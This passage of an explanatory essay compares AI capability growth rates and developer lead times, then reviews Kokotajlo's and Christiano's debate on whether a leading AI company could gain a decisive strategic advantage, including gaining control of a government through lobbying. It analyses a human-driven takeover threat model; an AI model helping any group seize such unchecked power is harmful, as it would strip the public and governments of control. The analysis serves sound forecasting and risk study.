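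| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.78 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 64 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 4,096 |

If the leader's models can complete tasks that take a person 27 hours, a developer three months behind would have reached 20 hours at the old pace, but only 15 at the new one. Either difference would be hard to detect given METR's margin of error, but a one-year lead would be obvious at either pace.

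The present pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier update, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would by then take up a large share of spending on computing and could no longer grow so easily. A doubling every 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year.

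Models that anyone can download give one indication of how far ahead the leader currently is. The strongest are Chinese, and on Epoch AI's index those of Moonshot and DeepSeek were four to six months behind the leader in August. If they trail by as much in time horizons, the leader's horizon is two to three times as long as theirs. At the old pace of growth, the same lags would have made it 1.5 to 1.8 times as long.

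Those figures compare public models. If the leading company has a private model three months ahead of its public one and Moonshot has nothing similar, the real lag is seven months and the factor is nearly four. Secrecy therefore widens the gap more when the field is moving faster.

Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that an advantage of this kind could be decisive even if Christiano is right that progress will be continuous. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead big enough to let one group take over the world if it chose to. Kokotajlo began with military history, estimating that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 Elo points stronger than the whole world of 1910, which corresponds to a 91% chance of winning. He concluded that at several points since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological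 lead would have been enough for conquest.

Christiano had said that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo reasoned that at that speed, a lead of four months to three years, which technology companies often have, would matter as much as a 30-year lead did then. He expected the leading AI companies to "go quiet" at some point, keeping their own discoveries secret while using what everyone else published. The leader would then need only a larger private stock of ideas than the next company, even if the rest of the world combined innovated faster. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

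Secrets can last long enough for such a gap to open. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. But Kokotajlo himself raised the strongest objection in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose one company has 90 ideas that its nearest rival lacks. If the rival finds 30 ideas a year, it needs three years to catch up. If everybody finds ideas ten times as fast, the rival needs less than four months to find the same 90.

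Kokotajlo explains the difference with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The table shows this case, which requires each company to depend on its own discoveries. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the lead in seconds shrinks a lot. The wind represents everything that AI companies learn from public research and one another's products.

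Whether a lead grows in importance therefore depends on how much the developers share. DeepMind published its methods, and others caught up with its first AlphaGo in about 12 to 18 months. AI companies now publish much less about how they train their best models, but observers can still track the results. If lead times between public models stay at four to six months while doubling times become shorter, the gap is widening, as it did between the two cars. If lead times shrink in step with doubling times, shared knowledge is mostly what keeps the gap from widening.

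Kokotajlo's correction weakened his conclusion, but he still thought that a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and easily win a war, and that it would need less and less time to do so as progress accelerated, but he did not think the same of a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight a government, because it might gain control of one through lobbying and political campaigns that its technology made far more effective.
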